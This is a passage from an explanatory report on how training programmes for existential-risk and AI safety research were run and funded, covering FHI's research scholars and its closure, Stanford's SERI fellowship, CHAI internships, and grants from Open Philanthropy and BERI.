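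This is a serious problem for a programme that aims to teach judgement, because people who lack judgement about a field cannot easily tell whether it is improving unless somebody who knows the field tells them. Several scholars missed having such a person. One of the few philosophers wanted more senior colleagues who could advise on philosophy, and sometimes felt academically isolated. A scholar with another specialism felt the same, and expected this to be common among people who wanted to study a narrow subject in depth.

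Others missed working in a team with a shared goal, or found Oxford itself isolating. One noticed that they were older or more experienced than some of the others. A scholar who mostly wrote code and blog posts felt rather separate from the rest of FHI.

Another scholar had given fewer talks and gone to fewer conferences than in the previous two years at an effective altruism organisation, because nothing at FHI pushed people to deal with the outside world. Asked to imagine that the programme had had no impact, Cotton-Barratt similarly suggested that scholars might have achieved more elsewhere, either because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation or because FHI had created too inward-looking a community.

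### How well the support matched the complaints

FHI had measures meant to address most of these problems. Scholars who could not decide what to do could talk to Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar, their advisers or one another, and FHI could arrange outside coaching. Project cycles gave scholars a deadline and a supervisor. Quarterly reviews made it harder for a scholar to drift for a whole year unnoticed. It is unclear when FHI introduced each measure, so some scholars may have been describing a time before these measures existed.

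The programme's support made up for the lack of structure better than for the lack of specialists. A personal adviser could help a scholar make a plan without being able to judge whether an argument in population ethics or a model of an epidemic was sound. Supervisors and board members could provide that expertise if scholars found the right people. FHI also paid for research visits. As members of the university, scholars could generally attend Oxford lectures, but they would not get academic credit and could not count on joining the smaller classes that went with the lectures.

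Cotton-Barratt agreed that the field had too few people to mentor all its promising newcomers, but did not think that one mentor should provide everything or that people should spend their whole careers inside effective altruism organisations. Cotton-Barratt thought FHI was a better place to learn which subjects mattered, while working with leading experts elsewhere was a better way to learn a specialist subject. On this view, the scholars who missed having senior specialists had noticed a real limit of the programme, which they could remedy by spending another part of their career somewhere else.

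More meetings would not have solved the isolation either, because a scholar could attend many of them and still have nobody to talk to about their own subject. One scholar already had too many talks, seminars and other sessions to attend, especially in the first year, and got less done as a result.

### What the scholars produced

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published a deliberately incomplete list of scholars' work that it was proud of. The list shows how varied their work was, but FHI warned that it favours public work over the large amount that scholars did in private. It also includes joint work, with no indication of how much the scholars contributed.

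The best-known work is a study of COVID-19 in 41 countries, published in *Science* in 2020 by 19 authors, some of them research scholars. They compared the early months of the pandemic across countries to estimate how much each kind of government measure slowed the virus. Closing schools and universities, closing many businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people all had large effects. Stay-at-home orders made comparatively little difference once the other measures were in place.

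Scholars also worked on EpidemicForecasting.org, which combined models of the epidemic with human forecasts and advised several governments. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day. Neither project would fit into a narrow programme on AI safety, and scholars could start on both quickly because they had no other assigned work.

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the "parliamentary approach" to moral uncertainty in 2021. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which every theory has delegates, with more seats for the theories the person finds more plausible. The delegates debate and vote on what to do, so theories the person finds less plausible still have some influence.

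Cremer and Jess Whittlestone worked on AI governance. In "Artificial Canaries" (2021), they proposed a way to identify early warning signs of major progress in AI, which they called canaries after the birds miners used to detect gas. Experts map which advances would make others possible. An advance that many others depend on is a good canary because reaching it suggests bigger changes may follow. FHI's list also includes "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 preprint on AI alignment.

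Besides doing research, scholars built a free forecasting website called Foretold.io, advised the Mexican government on its AI strategy and helped run several summer schools for younger people.

FHI tried to measure the programme's impact more directly. It asked scholars how useful the two years had been and what they would otherwise have done, and tracked where they went next. It also compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining, a particularly valuable comparison because those people were probably about as able and as interested in the field. Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish the results, since the group was so small that readers might have identified individuals, but liked the idea of releasing an anonymised summary later. None seems to have appeared before FHI closed.

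### The summer fellowship

FHI's Summer Research Fellowship was a much shorter version of the same idea. FHI took it over from the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2020. Because of the pandemic, the 27 fellows spent their six weeks working remotely.

The Future of Humanity Institute considered fellowship applicants ranging from people who had not yet started university to people with doctorates. It looked for clear thinking, interesting ideas and good judgement about which directions to pursue, much as it did in research scholars. Nearly half of the fellows chose to work on AI governance, but only three worked on technical AI safety. The others studied biological risks, macrostrategy or policy.

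Most fellows had a mentor, whom they usually met about once a week. FHI described the mentors as research scholars, but in 2020 they also came from other organisations, including OpenAI and MIRI. All of them volunteered, which made it possible to take on nearly three times as many fellows as the year before. The growth of CHAI's internship, by contrast, was limited by how much time its own members had to supervise interns.

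The organisers knew that six weeks was barely enough for a research project, and expected fellows to benefit mostly from meeting people, learning about the field and reconsidering their career plans. A fellow who decided that research was a bad choice might therefore count as a success. Like the scholars, some fellows struggled with open-ended work that had no clear measure of success.

### The DPhil scholarships

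FHI also funded conventional doctorates through its DPhil scholarships. Applicants first had to apply to an Oxford department. Once the departments had made their offers, FHI invited the candidates they recommended to fill in a separate application, as the University of Oxford explained when the scheme began. Scholarship holders could also take part in the scholars programme.

FHI could therefore choose only among people whom a department in an established discipline had already accepted, with a topic that someone there was willing to supervise. It could not use the scholarships to support a promising person with an unusual academic record, as it could, at least in principle, with the research scholars. But students got a supervisor who knew their subject, and a degree at the end. Sandberg recalls students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other fields.

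One person told Cotton-Barratt that they hesitated to recommend the scholars programme to life scientists considering a PhD, because employers in biosecurity cared so much about formal qualifications. Cotton-Barratt, who did not claim to be an expert on such careers, agreed that this counted against the programme but did not find it decisive. Scholars could spend their two years at FHI before a doctorate, which could help them choose a better topic, or after one. Cremer did the programme first, then won an FHI scholarship for a DPhil in computational neuroscience.

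## How Stanford's initiative began and trained students

SERI grew out of a course for first-year students. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford, began thinking about human extinction because he grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, beside an air base that was particularly vulnerable to Soviet missiles. In summer 2017 he wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of technology he had never met, and asked if he would like to teach a course on preventing extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who had studied the role of computers in nuclear war and then worked on climate change for decades. Edwards says in The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) that he accepted within half an hour.

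Stanford instructors first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019. They expected 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). About as many took the course the following year.

### The course

The course covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Each student researched one possible threat to human existence, coming up with it in the first assignment and looking for ways to reduce it in the second. In 2020 one student studied a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another studied how a misaligned AI system might cause extinction.

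Luby and Edwards spent much of the course on why people find such disasters hard to think about. One reason is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to things that come easily to mind. Nobody has lived through a nuclear winter, so the instructors assigned fiction alongside the academic reading to make such events easier to imagine. They also warned students about "silver bullet" solutions, like the lone hero who saves the world in a film, and preferred "silver buckshot", meaning many partial measures at once.

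Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) recounts that some of the students surprised Edwards by worrying more about AI becoming as capable as people and then destroying them than about AI that already existed or soon would, such as surveillance systems and autonomous weapons.

### What the students and the professors did

Luby told The Stanford Daily that someone from the effective altruism movement, "maybe Kuhan", had approached the two professors after the first course. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was the president of Stanford's effective altruism group. Open Philanthropy also contacted Luby, and made a first grant in December 2019, five months before SERI's official launch. The newspaper later corrected its article to make clear that Jeyapragasan had not connected the professors with Open Philanthropy and had designed SERI with others.

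SERI began with about 20 undergraduates, including some who had taken the course and some from the effective altruism group. Their first job was to design a summer programme. They must have started well before the launch on 15 May 2020, because five days later Jeyapragasan was already describing scores of detailed applications.

Luby and Edwards led SERI and continued to teach the course. Both were fellows of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), the Stanford research centre that came to host SERI. The students did most of the organising, but without the professors they would have struggled to get a university centre to host them. In April 2021 the students ran an online conference for more than 1,000 people, where the speakers included Stuart Russell, the head of CHAI.

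Students designed Stanford's programme largely for other students, whereas researchers at CHAI and FHI designed theirs for people with less experience than themselves. Amy Dunphy, an undergraduate who helped with SERI, stressed that its members were trying to build a community of people who cared about existential risks and enjoyed each other's company.

### The first summer and how to apply

The first fellowship ran remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020. SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 projects at $7,500 each.

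It is unclear exactly how many people applied or how many projects went ahead. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, but $2 million would pay the stipends of about 267 students, more than "scores" suggests. Either the figure included other costs or someone exaggerated. Students who were not accepted could do part-time projects or attend the speaker series.

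The newspaper's two articles also differ on how students found mentors. In May it reported that students had to find one before applying, but in June it said that SERI matched applicants with mentors who knew their subject. Perhaps SERI matched students who had not found anyone suitable.

SERI later wrote detailed advice for applicants, probably for the 2021 round. In Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI’s Summer Research Program*, it asked for a proposal of under 500 words with four parts:

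- a research question
- a method for answering it
- an argument that the project would help to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe
- the applicant's main doubts about the project

The third part was the most demanding. SERI wanted projects that would help prevent a catastrophe, not just projects on a relevant subject. For example, it said that a study of how climate change affects health in California was outside its scope, but a study of the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) was within it. Applicants also had to think about who might use their findings and how the findings would reach them.

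The rest of the advice was for beginners. SERI told applicants to check whether somebody had already answered their question, and suggested starting with the Wikipedia article and its references. It warned them that ten weeks was too short to work out how humanity should govern all of AI. It also held office hours for people who wanted help narrowing down an idea.

For further reading, SERI recommended publications from research institutes, including CHAI and FHI, and informal posts on two online forums about effective altruism and AI alignment. Edwards was less keen on the forums, telling The Washington Post in 2023 (in a report republished by Anchorage Daily News) that the writing was very readable but bypassed expert review, creating "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". The students who organised SERI had learned much of what they knew about existential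 risk from such writing, so SERI's leaders did not entirely agree about what counted as good research.

### During the fellowship

SERI has kept the same basic format. Each fellow works full-time on one project for ten weeks, with weekly advice from a mentor, who may be a professor, postdoctoral researcher or industry expert. Fellows also go to talks, discussion groups and social events. In 2021 the discussion groups included one on AI safety, one run with Cambridge University on biological risks, and one on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the FHI philosopher Toby Ord.

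By 2022 SERI no longer asked applicants for a proposal, and almost every fellow who answered a survey that summer said less than half of their project idea was their own. In this respect the fellowship had become more like CHAI's internship, where the mentor usually had an idea ready.

### Three projects from 2021

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine featured projects. One was about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they act, a subject CHAI had studied from the start. The simplest version assumes one person who chooses fairly sensibly, but the Stanford project dealt with several people at once, some of whom choose badly. A driver who brakes may like driving slowly, may expect another car to pull out, or may have misjudged the distance. A machine that ignores the last two possibilities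 can wrongly infer that the driver likes driving slowly. The project therefore looked at alternative assumptions about how people respond to one another.

Another project tried to put together balanced diets from "resilient foods", which people could still produce if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked out much of the sunlight and harvests failed.

A third argued that self-enforcing treaties reduce the risk from technology races. Countries racing to develop a powerful technology may neglect safety to avoid falling behind. They could agree to slow down, but no world police force would make them keep their word. A self-enforcing treaty doesn't need one, because each country is better off keeping to it than breaking it.

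At least two of the nine projects were about AI, the one on inverse reinforcement learning and one on how China makes AI policy. A third, on learning to give advice from users' feedback, was probably machine learning research. The others included a model of a bird flu outbreak and a study of nationalism, the media and nuclear risk in India. The first year's projects had been similarly varied. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from about 2021, earlier projects included a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a forecast of AI "takeoff" speeds, or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

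### Who could take part

*Summer research internship Stanford existential risks* (2021) announced that people anywhere could apply for a remote place in SERI's 2021 fellowship, though SERI later closed it to worldwide applicants again. FHI's own summer fellowship was closed that year, and some FHI staff offered to help with SERI's. In 2022, SERI held the in-person part of the programme in Berkeley rather than at Stanford.

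| Summer | Who could apply | Where fellows worked | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stanford undergraduates | Remotely | 10 to 20 projects planned |
| 2021 | Anyone in the world | Remotely | About 70 participants |
| 2022 | Anyone, but only remotely if they needed a visa | Berkeley or remotely | About 325 applicants and 30 participants |
| 2026 | Stanford undergraduates and master's students | Stanford campus | 164 applications, perhaps not all from one year |

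About one in ten applicants got a place in 2022, similar to the rate for FHI's summer fellowship in 2020. By 2025, only Stanford students could apply, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*.

### What would count as success

The quality of the fellows' research is a poor measure of SERI's first fellowship, although a research group can judge a new hire that way within a year or two. Most of the fellows were undergraduates who had not yet chosen a career, and a summer project let them find out, with little commitment, whether they liked research on catastrophic risks. Luby wanted to help such students build their skills, a more modest aim than producing important research in ten weeks.

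The results also take a long time to appear. A first-year student who took part in 2020 would normally graduate in 2023 and, if they went straight into a doctorate, finish it in about 2028. Founders Pledge warned donors that SERI's influence would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure, since it might be only one of many things that shaped a student's career. Vinjai Vale, for instance, said that the first-year course had led to his interest in the problems of AI. If Vale had then done a fellowship and joined an AI safety group, it would be hard to say how much the fellowship had contributed.

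By 2022 many fellows already expected to work on existential risk when they arrived. That summer SERI and two similar programmes, in Cambridge and Switzerland, asked their fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in work closely related to existential risk. The average answer was about 80% at the start and no higher at the end. The figures are rough because many fellows skipped at least one of the surveys, but with a starting average that high, the programmes had little room to persuade fellows. They could still help in other ways, since many fellows would otherwise have taken an unrelated internship or tried to study or do research alone.

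SERI's 2020 fellowship should therefore be judged mainly by whether the summer gave its undergraduates a lasting interest, and its 2022 fellowship by whether the fellows became better researchers or found suitable work sooner than they would have otherwise.

Some critics would not count more recruits to AI safety as a success. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, argued that the movement draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as racist algorithms used in mortgage decisions. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that these harms deserve a strong response too, but that the larger risks had received too little attention because people thought them speculative. His reply explains the foundation's choice of cause, but it doesn't address the concern that a talented student can only work on so many problems. The criticism applies more to clubs that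 work only on AI than to SERI, which has also paid students to study bird flu and nuclear war.

### SERI in 2026

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) was still running the fellowship in 2026, offering $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time research, only $500 more than in 2020. Fellows had to work on campus, where SERI gave them desks, and finish with a poster and a presentation. They also had to be Stanford students in the following academic year, so final-year undergraduates could apply only if they were staying on for a master's degree. Because of this rule, the fellowship can no longer lead straight into a first job, as it could for some people when it was open to everyone.

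SERI has also held a conference or symposium every year since 2023. The one on 3 April 2026 was about emerging technologies and, according to *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, offered a chance to see student research there for the first time. The programme, in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*, had eight main sessions lasting five and a quarter hours in total. Two of them, on geopolitics and on AI's effects on society, were explicitly about AI and took up 29% of the time, or 38% if Russell's opening session on emerging technology is included. The rest covered weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, defence against biological threats, and public attitudes to risk. No session was specifically about technical AI safety.

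Some of SERI's other work involves AI even less. The research listed on its website includes a study of cascading risks, in which one disaster sets off others. SERI also works with Luby's research group, Luby Lab. The 2025 publications in the lab's *Existential Risks* include papers on flooding and the mental health of teenagers in Bangladesh, landmine clearance, and the philosopher Michel Foucault.

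The two founders have disagreed about how much AI matters. In 2023 Luby found the arguments about extinction from AI persuasive and had rearranged his lessons to emphasize how near the danger was. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, although ChatGPT had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety.

Stanford students who wanted to work only on AI had other options by then. In 2022 SERI opened applications for the second round of a separate programme for aspiring alignment researchers (*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, 2022). That summer Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, announced the campus group Stanford AI Alignment. By July 2023 about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses, several times the number of fellows planned for SERI's first summer of funding.

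## Who paid and employed participants, and what university rules allowed

Open Philanthropy gave grants to Oxford to employ FHI's research scholars, so the scholars were university staff. It also gave grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity outside the universities, which paid stipends to interns and summer fellows at CHAI and SERI. Oxford's hiring freeze could therefore end the scholars programme, whereas a freeze at Berkeley would probably not have stopped CHAI's internship.

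### Paying through the university

Open Philanthropy chose which grants to make, but much of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Oxford had to accept each grant to FHI and pay it into the institute's account within the Faculty of Philosophy before FHI could use it to hire scholars on university contracts.

University employment probably helped scholars from abroad, since an employer can usually sponsor a visa. But it also meant FHI had to follow Oxford's rules on hiring and spending. Ough notes that every new employee had to fit into Oxford's pay structure, however much money FHI had. Appointment panels included outside faculty members, and Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose main field was not philosophy.

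The process could also be very slow. Once, after the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. They jokingly used "the Oxford" as a unit for this amount of work.

Universities usually keep part of a grant for overheads, such as buildings and administration. It is unclear how much Oxford kept, but Open Philanthropy's grants give a rough idea of the full cost of a scholar. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records two awards in May 2020, totalling £1,298,023, to hire future scholars. If this was all for the eight or so people FHI planned to recruit that year, it came to about £160,000 each over two years, more than twice the salary FHI had advertised for a senior scholar. The money left after salaries would have had to cover pensions, employer's taxes, programme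 staff, travel and any overheads.

### Paying through BERI

Andrew Critch, one of the researchers who offered to supervise the first interns in 2017, founded BERI that year. BERI began by helping CHAI with its website and events. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 to hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* justifies the grant on the grounds that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help.

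BERI had been running events, and Open Philanthropy soon gave it another $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, because professors and students had said they could make more progress with engineering support. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* lists a further $705,000 in November 2019, partly for machine learning researchers BERI had hired directly.

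BERI paid for the internship's stipends, software and computing. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), written by BERI's director, gives examples of what else the charity could do quickly, including paying contractors abroad, buying from suppliers a university did not support, and hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. By July 2023, BERI had provided more than $6 million of support to groups at several universities, including Oxford.

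But stipends generally come without the pension and legal protections of a job, and a charity may be able to pay someone in another country without being able to bring them to California. In 2022, when BERI supported SERI's summer fellowship, applicants who needed a visa could only take part remotely.

The best evidence of how much BERI helped is a survey it ran in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. On average, they thought 35% of the projects BERI had supported would not have happened without its help, and another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their time. Only one respondent said BERI had made any projects slower or more difficult.

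These figures probably overstate BERI's value. BERI mostly contacted people it had helped recently, fewer than half replied, and those who did were judging a free service. The averages also gave someone with one project as much weight as someone with ten. Still, the answers support Open Philanthropy's view that university administration was a real obstacle, and not only at Oxford.

Research groups that use BERI move administrative work to a small charity. In April 2026 BERI was looking for a deputy director who would eventually replace its director. The job combined accounting, grant management, legal coordination, staffing and international compliance, which BERI estimated would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation. If BERI failed to find a successor, many research groups could have trouble at once.

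Funders sometimes use both routes for one programme. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* describes two grants totalling $380,800 for a student summer fellowship. The university received $244,728, which leaves $136,072 for BERI.

### The grants

The table shows Open Philanthropy's main grants to the three groups and the grants to BERI specifically for interns or summer fellows.

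| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching CHAI | Whole institute |
| July 2018 | FHI | Up to £13,428,434 over three years | Research and the scholars programme | Whole institute |
| February 2020 | FHI | $939,263 | New DPhil positions | Trainees |
| May 2020 | FHI | £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) | Hiring future research scholars | Trainees |
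| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | CHAI's research and student training | Whole institute |
| January 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 over two years | Fellowships, research, careers, speakers and faculty support | Students and the initiative |
| March or May 2021 | BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for SERI's summer fellows | Trainees |
| 2021 | FHI | $3,121,861 over two years | Programmes for early-career researchers | Trainees |
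| June 2022 | BERI | $400,000 | SERI's summer fellowship | Trainees |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000, reportedly raised to $1,050,000, over two years | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns | Trainees |

The grants marked as mainly for trainees add up to about $7.3 million, if the higher figure for CHAI's interns is right. The three grants for whole institutes come to nearly $30 million, counting only the part of FHI's 2018 grant that Open Philanthropy had committed. Those grants also paid for some training, so total spending on trainees was higher than $7.3 million. At CHAI in particular, the money for interns, doctoral students and established researchers overlaps too much to calculate a cost per trainee.

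The renewal of CHAI's grant raised its annual support from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the current total, which changed in April 2024. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* describes a smaller grant of $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs.

The size of the internship grant is less certain. Open Philanthropy's original figure was $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, part of a database that copies the funder's descriptions, lists $1,050,000 and dates the change to May 2025. The increase is probably real, since the entry otherwise nearly matches the funder's wording, but only the copy gives the higher figure.

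The increase would also fit the programme's growth. Stipends at Berkeley were roughly $14,000 to $18,000 per intern, so $250,000 a year would pay for about 14 to 18 interns, not counting software or computing costs. The larger grant would pay for about 29 to 38, more than the 21 or so interns in 2025.

SERI's main grant, described in Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, paid for much more than the summer fellowship. BERI received $210,000 for summer 2021 stipends. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates this grant to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy later gave the date as March. At the previous summer's rate of $7,500 each, the grant would have paid for 28 fellows. SERI had about 70 participants that year, so it must have used other money as well, paid some people less or left some unpaid.

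The following year's grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, was nearly twice as large, although the programme had only about 30 participants. SERI held the in-person part in Berkeley that year, which may explain some of the cost. BERI also handled money for SERI's separate programme for alignment researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* records about $1 million for that programme's second cohort.

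### How FHI lost its staff

In October 2018, the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* announced the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The donation would cover the scholars programme until 2021 and pay for the DPhil scholarships. Only £6 million was committed up front, and the rest was for recruiting staff.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* made the remaining money conditional on successful hiring. This kept the funder from paying for researchers who never arrived, but it also meant that FHI could receive the full amount only if the faculty could process enough appointments. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated the figure, it had committed $12.25 million (roughly £9–10 million). Between a quarter and a third of the maximum was still uncommitted two and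 a half years into the three-year grant.

Sandberg says that a large part of FHI's grant remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to handle hiring and later imposed hiring freezes. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project, wanted to expand it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropist offered the money, but Oxford would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI wanted to use it to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. An outside charity such as BERI could solve this kind of problem. The year before, BERI had been given money to hire engineers for CHAI.

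In October 2020 FHI's governance team was still advertising research jobs at three levels of seniority. The hiring freeze began late that year, which surprised FHI. There was also a freeze on fundraising. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university, while Sandberg attributes both freezes to the faculty, so it is unclear who made the decision.

Despite the freezes, Oxford occasionally let FHI hire someone, and the $3.1 million grant for early-career researchers went through the university in 2021. Perhaps FHI had already negotiated that grant, or Oxford made an exception for it. It is unclear how much of the money FHI spent.

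FHI's short contracts made it especially vulnerable to a hiring freeze. If all 40 people at its peak had been on contracts of three years or less, and it had extended about 30% of them, about 12 people would have remained after three years without new hires. The actual decline was less neat, but FHI could lose most of its junior researchers without Oxford dismissing anyone.

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, for giving FHI more autonomy. According to FHI staff, this was badly received. In 2021 the governance team, by then FHI's largest, left to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it has been very successful since. FHI's junior researchers were also leaving as their contracts ended.

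In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the scholars programme, resigned too. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom was bad at delegating and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought that it was well-meant but had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

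Open Philanthropy then tried paying for some of FHI's needs from outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* records $400,000 paid in November 2021 through Effective Ventures, a charity closely connected with effective altruism. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records another £1.5 million a year later for the building FHI shared with several other organisations.

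This money could pay for offices and administrative help, but it did not give FHI permission to hire university researchers. FHI's staff also remained subject to university rules in a building the university did not run. For example, they could not use its nap room. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact colleagues or work for FHI. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

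### Why it closed

Sandberg calls FHI's last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Every former employee who discussed the freezes with Ough thought Oxford had intended them to restrict FHI's work. Bostrom described a basic conflict between a faculty that was used to replacing a philosopher when one retired and an institute that wanted to change direction quickly. He wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

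But Sandberg admits that FHI was partly at fault. It put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university. It also kept its informal way of working for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that being uncooperative had constantly done the institute serious harm.

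Some of the offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. None of this would justify closing a research institute, but a small administrative office might reasonably tire of it, especially when the institute had grown larger than the faculty and employed mostly non-philosophers.

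Oxford has said little in public about closing FHI. It said in a statement that it made the decision after considering how best to organise its research, as it regularly does. It recognised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue working in the field. Bostrom says Oxford told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

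The faculty's account is therefore mostly missing. Ough's article is more critical of FHI than Sandberg's history, but it also relies heavily on former staff, and the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy. The evidence shows that Oxford's restrictions stopped FHI from hiring, but it doesn't show that Oxford intended to destroy the institute.

The Global Priorities Institute, a younger group in the same faculty that also studied large questions about the future, outlived FHI. This suggests that the faculty's rules don't fully explain FHI's closure. Ough describes the younger institute as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. Philosophers judged work largely by papers in respected journals, whereas FHI cared more about ideas that might improve the world, whether or not they appeared in a journal.

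FHI's senior staff considered several solutions, including hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college and moving to the Faculty of Physics. They could also have left Oxford, as the governance team had, but many valued their connection with the university. They stayed, so Oxford remained their employer and could still decide whether the institute continued.

### Why CHAI and SERI were less exposed

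CHAI fitted its university better than FHI did. Russell and several of his collaborators were established professors. Most of CHAI's work could appear at ordinary machine learning conferences, so colleagues could easily see why it belonged in a computer science department. FHI also had established academics, but it employed many mathematicians, biologists and other specialists in a philosophy faculty.

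CHAI's use of BERI, an outside charity, also helped. Interns needed a mentor and usually a desk, but not a job at Berkeley, and CHAI could get engineers without creating university posts for them. FHI's scholars stayed for two years and were the sort of employees a university has to manage, so a similar arrangement would have changed FHI's programme considerably.

SERI had even less need to hire people. Luby and Edwards already worked at Stanford, and most participants in its original programme were students there. A summer stipend for a student is a much smaller commitment than a two-year contract. If SERI missed a summer, that year's applicants would be disappointed, but the programme could restart the next year with the same professors and new students.

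CHAI and SERI seem never to have faced a serious dispute with their universities, so none of this proves they would have survived one. BERI could keep paying interns if Berkeley refused to hire them, but it could not make Berkeley give them desks or make professors keep the centre open.

### Reliance on one funder

All three groups also relied on Open Philanthropy, and BERI's support did not end that dependence because much of its money for CHAI and SERI came from the same foundation. BERI itself had other donors. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists more than $7 million by July 2022 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, compared with more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Other donations would help keep BERI running if Open Philanthropy stopped giving, but it would still need new money for CHAI's interns.

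FHI had previously relied mainly on the Oxford Martin School, which provided 60% of its funding from 2005 to 2016. An insurance company and private donors provided 20% each. Even with several funders, FHI sometimes had to do less relevant research to cover its costs, whereas Open Philanthropy let it choose its own subjects. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI worth about $20.4 million, including $5.6 million specifically for scholars, DPhil students and other early-career researchers.

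Reliance on Open Philanthropy did not directly cause FHI's closure, since the institute had money it could not spend. It may have done some harm indirectly, because FHI no longer needed to satisfy conventional academic funders and so had less reason to produce work that the faculty valued. A wider group of donors might have encouraged FHI to keep up more of its academic connections, but would not have given it the power to hire.

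CHAI was more vulnerable to losing its funder's support. In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give the centre substantial support in the near future, and Russell did not plan to announce the centre without a large new grant. He already had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years, and he expected to need most of the total for existing work. He estimated that the centre could eventually spend $7 million a year, nearly three times what the 2021 grant provided.

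That grant was for five years from January 2021, so its original term ended around the start of 2026. It is unclear what has replaced it. The internship has had separate support through BERI, but stipends alone would not keep it going if CHAI could no longer support the PhD students who mentor most interns.

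## How workshops and camps outside universities differed

Organisers outside universities did not need a faculty to accept their grants or approve their staff, so they could start a programme within months and run it cheaply. Participants got only a few days or weeks of teaching and company, usually without pay. Three such programmes ran for at least part of 2016 to 2021: the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a series of short workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, and AI Safety Camp.

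### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

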